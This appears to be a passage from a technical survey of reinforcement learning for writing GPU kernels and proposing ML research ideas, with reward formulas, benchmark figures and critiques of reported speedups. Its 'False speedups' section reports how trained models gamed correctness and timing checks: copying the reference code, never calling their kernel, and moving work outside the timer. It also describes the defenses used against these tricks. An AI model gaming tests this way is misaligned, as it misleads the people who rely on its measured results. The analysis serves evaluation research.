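$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{4} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, S_i$$

Suppose the first version fails, the second is correct but runs at half the speed of PyTorch, the third is twice as fast as PyTorch, and the fourth fails. The scores are 0, 0.8, 2.3 and 0. The third version's reward is 2.3, the second's is 0.8 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 1.72, and the first's is 0.4 × 1.72 ≈ 0.69. The first version gets this reward even if the model threw it away and started again.

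Baronio and colleagues tested the model on 100 unseen tasks, 80 of which they had created using KernelBench's method. The model made 16 attempts at each task, with eight versions per attempt, and only the best result counted. Training raised the share of tasks solved from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup over PyTorch eager from 0.53 to 1.10, with unsolved tasks counted as zero. A copy trained on single versions also solved 82%, but its mean speedup was 0.85. Both trained models beat PyTorch on 43% of the tasks, so training on several versions seems to have increased the size of the speedups but not the number of tasks on which the model beat PyTorch.

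These are best-of-n results, and the average attempt was much weaker. After training, 46% of attempts produced a correct kernel, up from 11%, and the mean speedup across all attempts rose from 0.08 to 0.40. Dividing the mean speedup by the share of correct attempts gives an average speedup per correct kernel of about 0.7 before training and 0.9 after. Most of the fivefold gain therefore came from producing correct kernels more often, and the average correct kernel was still slower than PyTorch.

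Limited computing power kept training to 40 steps. In longer runs, the model's output eventually became repetitive nonsense. An early sign was that its usual opening, "Okay," turned into variants such as "Okay Amigos".

### Learning from scored variants

In ordinary GRPO or PPO, the reward updates the weights but does not appear in the prompt. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores in the prompt as well. Each prompt contains two earlier kernels with their speedups, and the model explains why one is faster, describes a new design and writes the code for it. The new kernel's score is used to update the weights, and the kernel can then appear in later prompts. Li and colleagues call this contrastive reinforcement learning. Before this stage, they fine-tune the model on CUDA code from several language models and then on its own working kernels.

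The first reported results were far too high. The original abstract of *CUDA-L1* gave an average speedup of 17.7x across KernelBench's 250 tasks and a maximum of 449x. On the paper's Hugging Face page, a user wrote that outside testers had found serious timing errors and weak baselines. Some timings stopped before the GPU had finished its work, and some kernels were correct only in the warm-up run. Other speedups came from PyTorch settings and features that the baseline did not use. The user tested five randomly chosen tasks without these advantages and found speedups below 1.5x.

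Li and colleagues corrected the timing and added stronger baselines. The current version of the paper reports an average speedup of 3.12× over KernelBench's default baseline and 2.77× over `torch.compile`. The median speedup over the default baseline is 1.42×, which is consistent with the outside user's small sample.

A few tasks account for much of the remaining average. The largest speedup is 120, which adds 119/250 = 0.48 to the mean. Another task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference program builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost entirely zeros, while the model's version multiplies each row by a single number and runs 64 times as fast. This improvement is real, but it comes from avoiding a wasteful calculation and takes little GPU expertise. Together, these two tasks provide about a third of the average gain.

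The results also come from the tasks used in training, as Dai and colleagues point out. They show what the whole process, including its archive of earlier kernels, found for those 250 programs, but not how well the trained model would do on new programs.

### Easy gains and slow operations

A policy can produce code that runs slightly faster than PyTorch without changing the part of the program that takes the most time. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this lazy optimization. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch.

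Their models write Triton, a Python-like language that is easier to use than CUDA. They first fine-tuned the models on GPT-5's attempts at about 8,000 tasks, then used reinforcement learning. A correct kernel earns a reward of 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3, and each version is also credited with the full rewards of later versions. A lazy kernel that runs about as fast as the reference earns 2, half the maximum for a single version, with little risk of being incorrect.

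As an eight-billion-parameter model trained, the share of Level 2 kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore ran a profiler, a tool that measures how long each operation takes, and used its output to reward work on the slow operations and to choose which samples to train on.

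Liu, Xu and colleagues also changed how GRPO calculates the advantage. They compare each rollout's reward with the average of the other rollouts in its group, so if four rollouts earn 4, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets an advantage of 4 instead of 3. GRPO normally includes the rollout's own reward in the average, which multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/N$ for a group of $N$. The reduction is only 6% for a group of 16 but 50% for a group of two, and groups can shrink in later turns as attempts end early.

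On Level 2, 31.6% of the final 14-billion-parameter model's kernels were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. Counting the best kernel from all turns raises the model's figure to 47.8%, but this is a best-of-n result.

### A larger model and a stepped reward

Dai and colleagues trained ByteDance's Seed1.6 as an agent that can profile the PyTorch program, write and compile CUDA, and revise it over up to 200 turns. They had found that a reward based on raw speedup favors tasks that are easy to speed up. Theirs has four levels:

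- −1 for an incorrect kernel
- 1 for a correct one
- 2 if it is also more than 5% faster than PyTorch eager
- 3 if it is more than 5% faster than both eager and `torch.compile`

The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of the text used to train such models, so a kernel contains many tokens to which the model assigns extremely low probability. The software that generates text and the software that updates the weights round numbers differently, and for such tokens these small differences made PPO's probability ratio fluctuate widely. Dai and colleagues fixed this by first training the model on single answers, then using it to collect agent attempts. They fine-tuned the policy on the successful attempts and trained the critic to predict rewards from the collected attempts. Training then remained stable for at least 150 steps.

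The next table gives the results on KernelBench, whose Level 3 tasks are whole network architectures. Speedups are geometric means, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast average to 1.

| Level | Correct, before → after | Speedup over `torch.compile`, before → after | Claude Opus 4.5, same baseline | CUDA Agent over eager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% → 100% | 1.25 → 1.87 | 1.54 | 2.48 |
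| 2 | 74% → 100% | 0.50 → 2.80 | 1.60 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 42% → 94% | 0.40 → 1.52 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| All | 74% → 98.8% | 0.69 → 2.11 | 1.46 | 2.60 |

Overall, 96.8% of the trained agent's kernels were faster than `torch.compile`. The paper's abstract gives 100%, 100% and 92% for the three levels, but the detailed results give 97%, 100% and 90%, which match the overall figure.

The mean speedup presumably covers only correct kernels, since a single failure counted as zero would make a geometric mean zero. Fewer failures therefore cannot explain the increase. On Level 2, correct kernels went from half the speed of `torch.compile` to nearly three times its speed. This is much clearer evidence than Kevin's averages that the code improved, although the newly solved tasks may have been easier to speed up.

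The stepped reward led to surprisingly large speedups, given that a kernel 6% faster than both baselines earns as much as one that is five times as fast. This may be because methods that reliably clear the threshold, such as fusing a whole sequence of operations, often clear it by a wide margin.

### False speedups

The simplest way for a model to fake a kernel is to submit the reference program itself. Baronio and colleagues found that small models copied the PyTorch reference code or wrote kernels that fell back on it when they failed. A copy passes every correctness test and earns a reward for running at about the same speed as the original.

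GRPO can train a model to keep copying after just one such copy. If 15 of 16 kernels get zero reward and one gets a positive reward, that one has an advantage of about 3.9, however small its reward. A model that cannot yet write working kernels therefore learns mostly from the copies. Baronio and colleagues switched to QwQ-32B partly for this reason. The larger model still tended to rewrite only simple operations and leave the compute-intensive convolution in PyTorch, so they gave zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's functional operators.

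Other tricks affect the measurement. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the model wrote a kernel but never called it, and also skipped the real computation in the mode used for timing. They now record which kernels run, test the program in both of PyTorch's modes and reject it if no Triton kernel runs in either. Before Li and colleagues corrected their timing code, it reported an 18-fold speedup for a program that computed no faster but had moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not measure.

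Capping the reward limits the damage from undetected tricks. The table shows the reward each method would give a single kernel, assuming the same speedup over every baseline and leaving out credit from later versions.

| Kernel | Kevin | Dr. Kernel | CUDA Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Correct, half as fast as the baseline | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, twice as fast | 2.3 | 3 | 3 |
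| Apparently 100 times as fast | 100.3 | 4 | 3 |

Under Kevin's reward, one false 100-fold speedup would also make the advantages of the legitimate kernels in its group nearly equal. If the other 63 versions score around 1, the standard deviation is about 12, so a 0.5 difference in score between two legitimate kernels becomes a difference of only 0.04 in advantage.

Dai and colleagues prevent the agent from editing the test scripts, block PyTorch's ready-made functions and give it no web access. But they follow KernelBench in checking only five random inputs, whereas Li and colleagues use 1,000 because they found five too few. More inputs of the same kind may not be enough either. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench does not vary the inputs' shape or memory layout, and describes a kernel that used GPU threads incorrectly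 but still passed. The 98.8% pass rate has the same limitation.

Reward hacking has persisted with newer benchmarks and stronger models. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to KernelBench, lists code that calls high-level operators instead of containing a real kernel among the common hacks. *SOL-ExecBench*, a newer benchmark from NVIDIA, fixes the GPU's clock speed, clears its cache and scans submissions for known tricks. Its creators rejected 14.5% of the submissions in their own agent runs as reward hacks, according to *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

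### New operations, shapes and hardware

Two of the four projects provide good evidence of transfer to new operations. Kevin's 100 test tasks were not in its training set, and CUDA Agent's training set excluded tasks that closely resembled KernelBench's. CUDA Agent's speedup over `torch.compile` was smaller on Level 3, which consists of whole architectures, than on Level 2, but it still did much better than its base model on Level 3. In both projects, the test tasks had the same format as the training tasks, a short PyTorch program with fixed inputs.

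The fixed inputs matter because a kernel can be written for one array size and fail on another. Baronio and colleagues note that their speedups hold only for the sizes they tested on their H200 GPUs. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on AMD hardware. The agents could see several input shapes while they worked, and the final test added unseen ones.

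When the agents started from an existing kernel, their improvements mostly carried over to new shapes. When they wrote a kernel from a PyTorch program, many kernels that passed on the visible shapes failed on new ones, often because the agent had hard-coded assumptions about size. KernelBench tasks are of this second kind. Younesian and colleagues did not test models trained on kernels, but rewarding a policy on a single shape gives it even less incentive to write code that handles others.

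Li and colleagues took the kernels their model had optimized for the A100 and ran them on four other GPUs. The median speedup fell from 1.42 to between 1.18 and 1.34, so the typical kernel kept part of its advantage. The mean was more erratic, rising to 3.85 on the H100, because a few large speedups dominate it. The experiment did not test whether the model could adapt its methods to a new GPU.

### Stronger baselines

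*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) tested Dr. Kernel against the expert-written kernels that production software uses. The table compares Dr. Kernel with Claude Code, a general coding agent. Speedups are geometric means over the correct kernels.

| Production kernels | Dr. Kernel: correct | Dr. Kernel: speedup | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 single operations | 31 | 0.93 | 47 | 1.81 |
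| 64 fused operations | 18 | 0.59 | 64 | 2.66 |
| 21 network layers | 4 | 0.97 | 20 | 4.74 |

Dr. Kernel beat the production version on only 24 of the 132 tasks. Fused operations, where it had outscored GPT-5 on KernelBench, were its weakest category here. KernelBench's Level 2 combines operations at random, according to Oliaro and colleagues, so PyTorch is unlikely to have a fused kernel for those combinations. Production software often has one already, and fusing the operations is then not enough to beat it.

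The comparison with Claude Code is uneven, since Claude Code uses a much stronger model and typically worked for hours on each operation. Dr. Kernel was also tested on an unfamiliar task format and a newer GPU, the B200. But the result shows that a model can do well on KernelBench without being useful against software that experts have already optimized.

Even real gains shrink when the kernels go into a complete model. If a kernel accounts for 10% of the running time and becomes five times as fast, the total falls by only 8%. Oliaro and colleagues put each agent's winning kernels into 11 complete models, and only 22 of the 110 combinations of agent and model ran correctly without changes. After they removed the kernels that caused failures, the overall speedups were between 0.96 and 1.25. Dr. Kernel's was 0.98 or 0.99, depending on how it had generated the kernels, so the models ran slightly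 slower overall.

The choice of baseline can also change the reported speedup of the same code. Qu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 with frozen weights, together with an archive of past attempts, to write kernels that ranked first on three of SOL-ExecBench's public leaderboards. The kernels were 11.2 times as fast as `torch.compile` on the team's own GPUs and 4.47 times as fast as the benchmark's optimized baseline on the official site. The team attributes a factor of 2.11 in this difference to `torch.compile` being a weaker baseline and a factor of 1.19 to its own GPUs' faster clock.

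Their success also makes search by a strong general model an alternative to training a specialist one. But Claude Opus 5.5 may have received similar training before its release, so their success does not show that training on kernels is unnecessary.

Comparing kernels with the hardware's theoretical limit avoids the need to choose a baseline. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) does this using operations and input shapes recorded from production systems. Kernels written by six leading coding agents reached at most about 10% of that limit.

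### Diagnosis or a stock of known methods

An engineer speeding up an unfamiliar program has to find out what is slowing it down and then choose a fix. A policy could instead earn most of the available reward on KernelBench by learning a few fixes that usually work, such as fusing operations, and applying them everywhere.

The lazy kernels are evidence that the policies diagnosed poorly, since they often rewrote an easy operation instead of the one that took the most time. This may have been a reasonable response to the reward. It could also reflect weak execution, if the policies knew which operation was slow but could not write a faster version. Rewards based on profiling make the slow operation worth attempting, but the profiler then does part of the diagnosis. CUDA Agent's instructions likewise tell it to profile the program first and then work on the bottlenecks in the profile.

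Li and colleagues make the strongest claim, reporting that their model identifies bottlenecks that are not obvious and rejects changes that look helpful but slow the program down. The model has to explain its choices before it writes code, but these explanations are weak evidence because the reward does not depend on them. The same is true of the plans in Yang and colleagues' Kaggle experiments.

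Mahmud and colleagues trained a small network to recognize features of fast CUDA programs, such as orderly memory access and few synchronization points, and added its score to the reward. This comes close to rewarding known optimizations directly, because a policy can raise the score by using a familiar pattern whether or not it addresses the program's bottleneck.

Studies of frozen models suggest that the choice of method limits results. The study of production kernels found that agents still fell short mainly because they lacked specialized knowledge, not general coding ability. *D2K-Bench* (2026) also cites work by Hari and colleagues in which directions from experts improved the agents' final kernels. But when Qu and colleagues required their agents to read reference material that had been optional, the results did not measurably improve.

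None of these experiments separates diagnosis from recall in a trained policy. An experiment could do so by giving the policy the same operation at two sizes, one limited by memory traffic and the other by arithmetic, without a profile. A policy that can diagnose the bottleneck should try different changes in the two cases before it sees any timings.

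## Training an idea generator while another model runs the experiments

In the kernel studies, one model both chooses a change and writes the code for it, so it is hard to tell whether a better result comes from better choices or better coding. Si and colleagues divide the work between two models. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, proposes an idea in prose, and a second model turns it into code. Reinforcement learning updates only Qwen3-30B, so a higher reward cannot come from the trained model writing better code.

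Of these projects, training only the idea generator comes closest to training judgment alone. But the idea generator can also increase its reward by choosing ideas that are easy for the second model to implement. In the experiments, the average reward rose while the best ideas got no better, and the proposals narrowed to a few simple changes.

### Two tasks and a fixed executor

The first task is to improve a recipe for teaching mathematics to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The baseline recipe uses GRPO for a fixed amount of time and reaches 48.0% accuracy on validation problems. An idea's reward is the highest validation accuracy the small model reaches during the run. The second task is the 25-minute version of the nanoGPT speedrun, where the baseline has a loss of 3.255 and the reward is one divided by the final loss. On both tasks, an idea that produces no valid result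 gets a reward of zero.

The proposer receives the baseline code and a request for an improvement. It writes a thinking trace and then an idea, in at most 8,192 tokens, and only the idea goes to the executor. The executor gets ten versions of the code change from its coding model. If a version does not fit into the baseline code, the coding model can revise it up to twice. The executor then submits the first version that fits, without a trial run to find bugs. A bug ends the experiment, and even a good idea then gets zero.

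Si and colleagues train the proposer with GRPO, one task at a time. Every idea in a group answers the same prompt, and the groups are large. The mathematics task uses 256 ideas per group, each tested on one GPU. The nanoGPT task uses 128 ideas per group, each tested on eight GPUs, so running a whole group at once takes 1,024 GPUs.

The proposer decides how to improve a given program, but not what to study. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) treats choosing a direction separately, because researchers often have to do it before they have a reliable measure of success.

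### A higher average without better ideas

The average reward on the mathematics task rose from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds of training, and on nanoGPT it rose from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds. The best reward in each round fluctuated on both tasks, with no clear upward trend. Si and colleagues consider the best reward more important than the average, since one breakthrough is worth more to research than many safe ideas.

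Even the higher averages are below what the unchanged baseline code would score, which is 0.480 on the mathematics task and 1/3.255 = 0.307 on nanoGPT. The averages are this low because failed runs count as zero.

Si and colleagues describe the nanoGPT improvement as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Up to rounding, these figures are the reciprocals of the average rewards, 0.194 and 0.246. Those averages include the zeros for failed runs, so the losses do not show how well the working runs trained.

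### How much a higher success rate could explain

If $p$ is the share of ideas that run successfully and $q$ is the average reward of those that do, the overall average is

$$\bar r = p\,q$$

$\bar r$ can rise because more runs succeed or because $q$ rises. If every successful nanoGPT run had only matched the baseline, $q$ would have stayed at 0.307, and the success rate would have risen from 0.194/0.307 = 63% at the start to 0.246/0.307 = 80% at the end. A higher success rate could therefore account for the whole improvement, even if no idea beat the baseline. The same calculation for the mathematics task gives a rise from 53% to 71%.

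This is only an illustration, because the successful runs may not have matched the baseline. In a separate search with frozen models on nanoGPT, GPT-5's working algorithmic ideas had an average loss of about 3.9. If Qwen's first working ideas were equally poor, with a $q$ of 1/3.9 = 0.256, the initial success rate would have been 76%. If the final success rate was 80% with baseline-level results, most of the gain would then have come from the quality of the working ideas, though the proposer would have improved by giving up harmful changes rather than by finding better ones.

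The reported execution rates fit the first calculation but cannot confirm it. When GPT-5 implemented ideas from several models, between 42% and 78% of them ran, and Claude models that implemented their own nanoGPT ideas succeeded about 90% of the time or more, so rates of 63% and 80% are plausible. For the reinforcement learning runs, Si and colleagues compare success rates only between the ideas with the longest and shortest thinking traces, and only over the first 20 rounds. The success rate for each round and the average reward of the successful runs would show whether the first calculation is correct.

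On nanoGPT, the reward depends much less on an idea's quality than on whether the run crashes. The best loss that any model reached in the search was 3.141, which would give a reward of 0.318. That is only 0.011 above the baseline's 0.307, while a crash loses the full 0.307, about 27 times as much.

GRPO's scaling does not change this. In a group where 63% of ideas match the baseline and the rest fail, an idea that matches the baseline has an advantage of 0.76 and a failed idea has −1.31. An idea that tied the record would have 0.84, so a record-tying idea gets only about 10% more weight in the update than one that matches the baseline.

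### The collapse onto two ideas

At the start of the nanoGPT training, 51 of the 128 proposals in a round were versions of two ideas, and by the end 119 were. One idea replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, an older way of keeping the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. The other idea keeps a running average of the model's weights during training and uses it for evaluation.

The second idea is sensible, and the best nanoGPT recipe from each of the three frontier models in the search includes it. But those recipes combine it with many other changes, whereas the trained proposer mostly stopped trying anything else. Only 9 proposals in the last round were for something other than the two ideas, compared with 77 in the first. If each of those had a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough in a round would have dropped from 54% to 9%.

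A simplified policy shows why this kind of collapse happens. Suppose the policy picks from a fixed list of ideas, where idea $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and average reward $r_i$, and the policy gives each idea a score $z_i$ that determines its probability through a softmax. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the policy learns about an idea only when it proposes that idea. The two common ideas, counted as one option, make up 51 of 128 proposals. If that option and an idea that appears once in 128 earn the same above-average reward, the common option gets an update 51 times as large, so the rare idea falls further behind even though it is just as good. Even if the rare idea tied the nanoGPT record, its update would be hardly any larger.

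The thinking traces also became much shorter, while the length of the ideas stayed about the same. Ideas that followed long traces failed more often. Si and colleagues suggest that longer thinking leads to more complex ideas, which the executor is less likely to implement, so the policy learns to think less. The token limit may also have contributed, because a trace that used all 8,192 tokens would leave none for the idea.

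The collapse did not make the proposals fully reliable. If working runs matched the baseline and 80% of the final ideas worked, about 26 of the 128 failed. Even if those failures included all 9 unusual ideas, the two simple ideas failed about one time in seven. If they failed less often, some of their working versions must have trained worse than the baseline.

### Evolutionary search on the same tasks

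Si and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on the same two tasks with three frozen models: GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Claude-4.5-Opus. Each model implemented its own ideas. Each later batch in the search contains variants of ideas that beat the baseline, along with ideas that differ from a random sample of earlier ones. The second group starts at half of the batch and shrinks as the search goes on.

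On the mathematics task, Sonnet achieved the best result, 69.4%, compared with the baseline's 48.0%. The best student on the leaderboard of a Stanford course that set the same problem reached 68.8%. On nanoGPT, Opus found the recipe that cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, with a loss of 3.141. This is 1.8 times as fast as the baseline. The best human entry takes under 2.1 minutes, about 17 times as fast as the baseline.

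Some of these gains came from trying many ideas. In a separate test without feedback, the best of 50 ideas from Sonnet scored 60.4% on the mathematics task, more than halfway from the baseline to 69.4%. On nanoGPT, the best of 50 ideas from Opus achieved only about a sixth of the gain, with a loss of 3.237, so feedback seems to have mattered more there. In a direct comparison on nanoGPT, GPT-5's search was clearly better from the second round on than the best of an equal number of independent ideas.

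The search also tried far fewer ideas, with 500 per model on the mathematics task and 800 on nanoGPT, compared with about 10,200 and 8,700 for reinforcement learning. But the comparison is not a fair test of the two methods, because the search used much stronger models to propose ideas. Si and colleagues do not report a search with Qwen3-30B, which would have shown whether the difference in results came from the training method or the weaker model.

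The search also benefits from prompts that contain earlier ideas and their results. The best Opus recipe widens part of the network, adds two kinds of skip connection, averages the weights and changes at least five training settings. Several single changes proposed by Opus reached losses of 3.239 to 3.252, barely below the baseline's 3.255. The search can combine such small gains over several rounds. In the main reinforcement learning runs, every proposal started from the same baseline code with no record of earlier results, so the proposer would have had to write a whole combination at once.

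### Hyperparameter changes and new algorithms

Si and colleagues used a language model to classify the ideas from the search as hyperparameter ideas, which change settings that the baseline code already offers, or algorithmic ideas, which require new code. The table gives the average and best results for each kind. Higher is better for mathematics, and lower is better for nanoGPT.

| Task and model | Share of hyperparameter ideas | Hyperparameter: average / best | Algorithmic: average / best |
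|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% / 50.2% | 44.5% / 60.0% |
| Mathematics, Sonnet | 41.1% | 48.4% / 69.4% | 45.0% / 67.4% |
| Mathematics, Opus | 3.7% | 44.4% / 50.4% | 46.5% / 61.6% |
| nanoGPT, GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 / 3.195 | 3.894 / 3.170 |
| nanoGPT, Sonnet | 31.3% | 3.251 / 3.208 | 3.679 / 3.208 |
| nanoGPT, Opus | 8.7% | 3.329 / 3.147 | 3.419 / 3.141 |

In mathematics, Sonnet's winning idea was to replace GRPO's clipped objective with a plain policy gradient that uses the group's average as its baseline. This counts as a hyperparameter change, because the code already included the option and Sonnet only had to select it and tune the other settings. Sonnet reached 69.4% in an early round, then kept returning to the same finding and did not improve further. A search can therefore also narrow without any change to the model's weights.

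On nanoGPT, hyperparameter ideas did better on average than algorithmic ideas for all three models, but each model's best result came from an algorithmic idea or was a tie between the two types. Comparing the best results somewhat favors algorithmic ideas, because there were many more of them. The best of Opus's roughly 70 hyperparameter ideas came within 0.006 of the lowest loss from its roughly 730 algorithmic ideas.

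### The objective or the executor

The proposer's best ideas did not improve, and there are two main explanations. One is that GRPO maximizes the average reward, so it favors ideas that reliably earn some reward. The other is that the executor fails on complicated ideas, which then look worse than they are. Si and colleagues mention both problems, along with a lack of variety in the original model, but did not run an experiment to separate them.

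There is good evidence that the executor misjudges ideas. Most coding errors occurred when an idea needed complicated changes or software that was not installed. In one successful idea, Opus limited how far training could change an answer's early tokens, which gave 59.8% accuracy. A version that also set a different limit for each group of answers failed to run.

Two other ideas closely resembled methods from papers that had appeared within the previous three months. One, which rewards a model for giving varied answers to the same question, scored 19.2% in this system, far below the baseline. The other, which mixes information from the last few tokens into each token before the attention layers, failed to run. These methods might not have helped on tasks this small. But if a trained proposer had suggested them, training would have steered it away from both, whether the idea or the code was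 at fault.

The paper and *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), the thesis of one of the paper's two lead authors, both describe these execution failures as noise in the reward. Random noise would average out over enough proposals, but failures that mostly affect complicated ideas bias the reward against those ideas, and training on more samples would only strengthen the proposer's tendency to avoid them.

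A perfect executor would probably not have solved the problem, though. The averages in the table leave out failed runs, and on nanoGPT they are still better for hyperparameter changes. A proposer trained to maximize the average would therefore be rewarded for avoiding new algorithms even if all of its code worked. The evidence from the mathematics task is weaker, because the averages there are closer and Opus's algorithmic ideas had a better average than its hyperparameter changes.

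The two causes also reinforce each other. Suppose a safe idea always runs and matches the baseline, while an ambitious one ties the best result from the search whenever it runs. To earn the same average reward, the ambitious idea must run 0.307/0.318 = 96% of the time on nanoGPT and 48.0/69.4 = 69% on the mathematics task. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas for the mathematics task, only 42% of them ran.

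If the aim were to find the best result, a failed run would waste computing time but not count against the idea. The evolutionary search works this way, since it builds on ideas that beat the baseline and can ignore the rest. Its executors also failed on some ideas, and it still found better ones. This suggests that the averaging objective causes much of the damage, and that a weak executor does more harm under that objective than in a search. But the search's stronger models could also explain its success.

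Leaving failed runs out of the update, instead of giving them a reward of zero, would help separate the causes of the collapse. If the proposals still collapsed, the penalty for failure could not be the main cause. Zhou and colleagues already leave out scripts that exceed their time limit.

### Attempts to keep the proposals varied

Si and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added a random sample of the previous round's ideas and their results to the prompt. This gave the proposer some of the information that the evolutionary search uses, but the reward did not improve much in the early rounds.

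The second remedy rewarded longer outputs. It stopped the thinking traces from shrinking, but the total reward did not rise. Si and colleagues capped the length reward at 0.3 to keep it from dominating the accuracy reward. But the average accuracy reward at the start of the main run was only 0.253, so the proposer could earn as much reward by writing more as by proposing a typical idea.

The third remedy penalized proposals that shared many words with those from the previous round. Similarity between rounds stayed steady and the average reward rose, but not clearly faster than in the main run. Word overlap is a crude measure of variety, since a proposer can describe the same method in different words.

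Si and colleagues made all three attempts on the mathematics task, although the count of repeated ideas comes from nanoGPT. They stopped the attempts early when they saw no clear gains. The results are therefore weak evidence against any of the remedies. A penalty for repetition could be worthwhile even without raising the average, if it improved the best idea found over a full run.

Variety can also come from training before reinforcement learning. ML-Agent first fine-tuned its model on deliberately varied edits, and the model's gain on held-out tasks disappeared without that step. Similar fine-tuning might help Qwen3-30B, since two ideas made up 40% of its nanoGPT proposals before any training.

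Yang calls for learning algorithms that keep exploring while they optimize. Later projects have tried objectives that favor the best result over the average. Tian and Yang's bonus for beating every earlier attempt is a step toward such an objective, but their ten steps of nanoGPT training were probably too few to show whether the bonus prevents a collapse like Qwen3-30B's over 68 rounds.

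## Training on a single open problem to find one best solution

Si and colleagues' proposer got a higher average reward without finding better ideas. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) drop the goal of a high average. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses test-time training (TTT), which updates the model's weights while it works on the one open problem it has to solve. The method returns only the best solution it finds, so a policy that fails on almost every attempt still succeeds if one attempt sets a new record.

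A solution is either a piece of code, such as a GPU kernel, or a mathematical object that the model's code constructs. The reward is based on its speed, its test score or the bound it proves, and an invalid solution gets zero. At each step, the method picks eight earlier solutions, the model writes 64 attempts to improve each one, and the method then updates the model's weights once. Fifty steps produce 25,600 attempts.

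The policy is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and training changes only a small set of added weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate a cost of about $500 per problem based on the number of tokens, which excludes the cost of running the attempts.

### The entropic objective

TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with the entropic objective:

$$J_\beta(\theta; s) = \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\right]$$

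Here $s$ is the earlier solution in the prompt, $a$ is the new attempt, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective favors high rewards. When $\beta$ is close to zero, maximizing $J_\beta$ is nearly the same as maximizing the average. As $\beta$ grows, the best attempt matters more and more. In the gradient, each attempt has the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\right]}$$

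The average weight is 1, so the advantage is $w(a) - 1$. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Reward | $e^{2R}$ | Weight | Entropic advantage | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | −0.94 | −1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.42 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.42 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 3.10 | +2.10 | +1 |

Only the best attempt becomes more likely. Subtracting the mean gives the two middling attempts an advantage of zero, while the entropic objective makes them less likely. If one of them had scored 1.5, subtracting the mean would have reinforced it too, with an advantage of +0.375, but the entropic objective would have given it an advantage of −0.03.

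A fixed $\beta$ is hard to choose. Early in training, a large value lets a few lucky attempts dominate the update. Later, improvements become tiny, and with $\beta = 2$ a reward of 1.01 gets only 2% more weight than a reward of 1.00. TTT-Discover therefore sets $\beta$ separately for each group of $N$ attempts by solving

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n \log(N q_n) = \ln 2, \qquad q_n = \frac{e^{\beta r_n}}{\sum_m e^{\beta r_m}}$$

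where $r_n$ is the reward of attempt $n$ and $q_n$ is its share of the total weight. The left side measures how concentrated the weight is. It would equal $\ln 2$ if half of the group shared all the weight equally. For the four attempts in the table, the rule gives a $\beta$ of about 2.1.

This makes the update independent of the reward scale. If 63 attempts tie and one scores higher, that one gets a weight of about 20, however small its lead. Near a record, where real improvements are small, this keeps the training signal strong. But if the lead comes from random variation in timing, the update reinforces an attempt that was no better than the rest. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect.

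The mathematical tasks avoid this problem because a program can check a bound exactly. For GPU kernels, Yuksekgonul and colleagues time the most promising candidates three more times before choosing one. This makes the final choice more reliable, but the model's weights have already been updated using the noisy timings.

The full advantage also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\theta_0}$:

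$$A(a; s) = w(a) - 1 - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid s)}$$

On most tasks $\lambda$ is 0.1, so an attempt that is ten times as probable as it was under the starting model loses 0.23. Without a restraint like this, repeated updates on one problem could quickly pull the policy toward a few early successes.

### Choosing which solution to build on

The method keeps an archive of up to 1,000 solutions and picks starting points with a rule adapted from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero:

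$$\text{score}(s) = Q(s) + c\,\Delta\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward of any attempt starting from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if the policy has not yet tried to improve it. AlphaZero uses the average instead of the maximum. The second term encourages exploration. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, $n(s)$ counts how often the search has built on $s$ or its descendants, and $T$ is the total number of such expansions. The constant $c$ is 1, and $\Delta$ is the range of rewards in the archive.

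The method therefore picks a slightly worse solution that has had few tries over a better one that has had many. It also never picks a solution and its ancestor or descendant in the same step, which spreads the tries over different branches.

### Results in four domains

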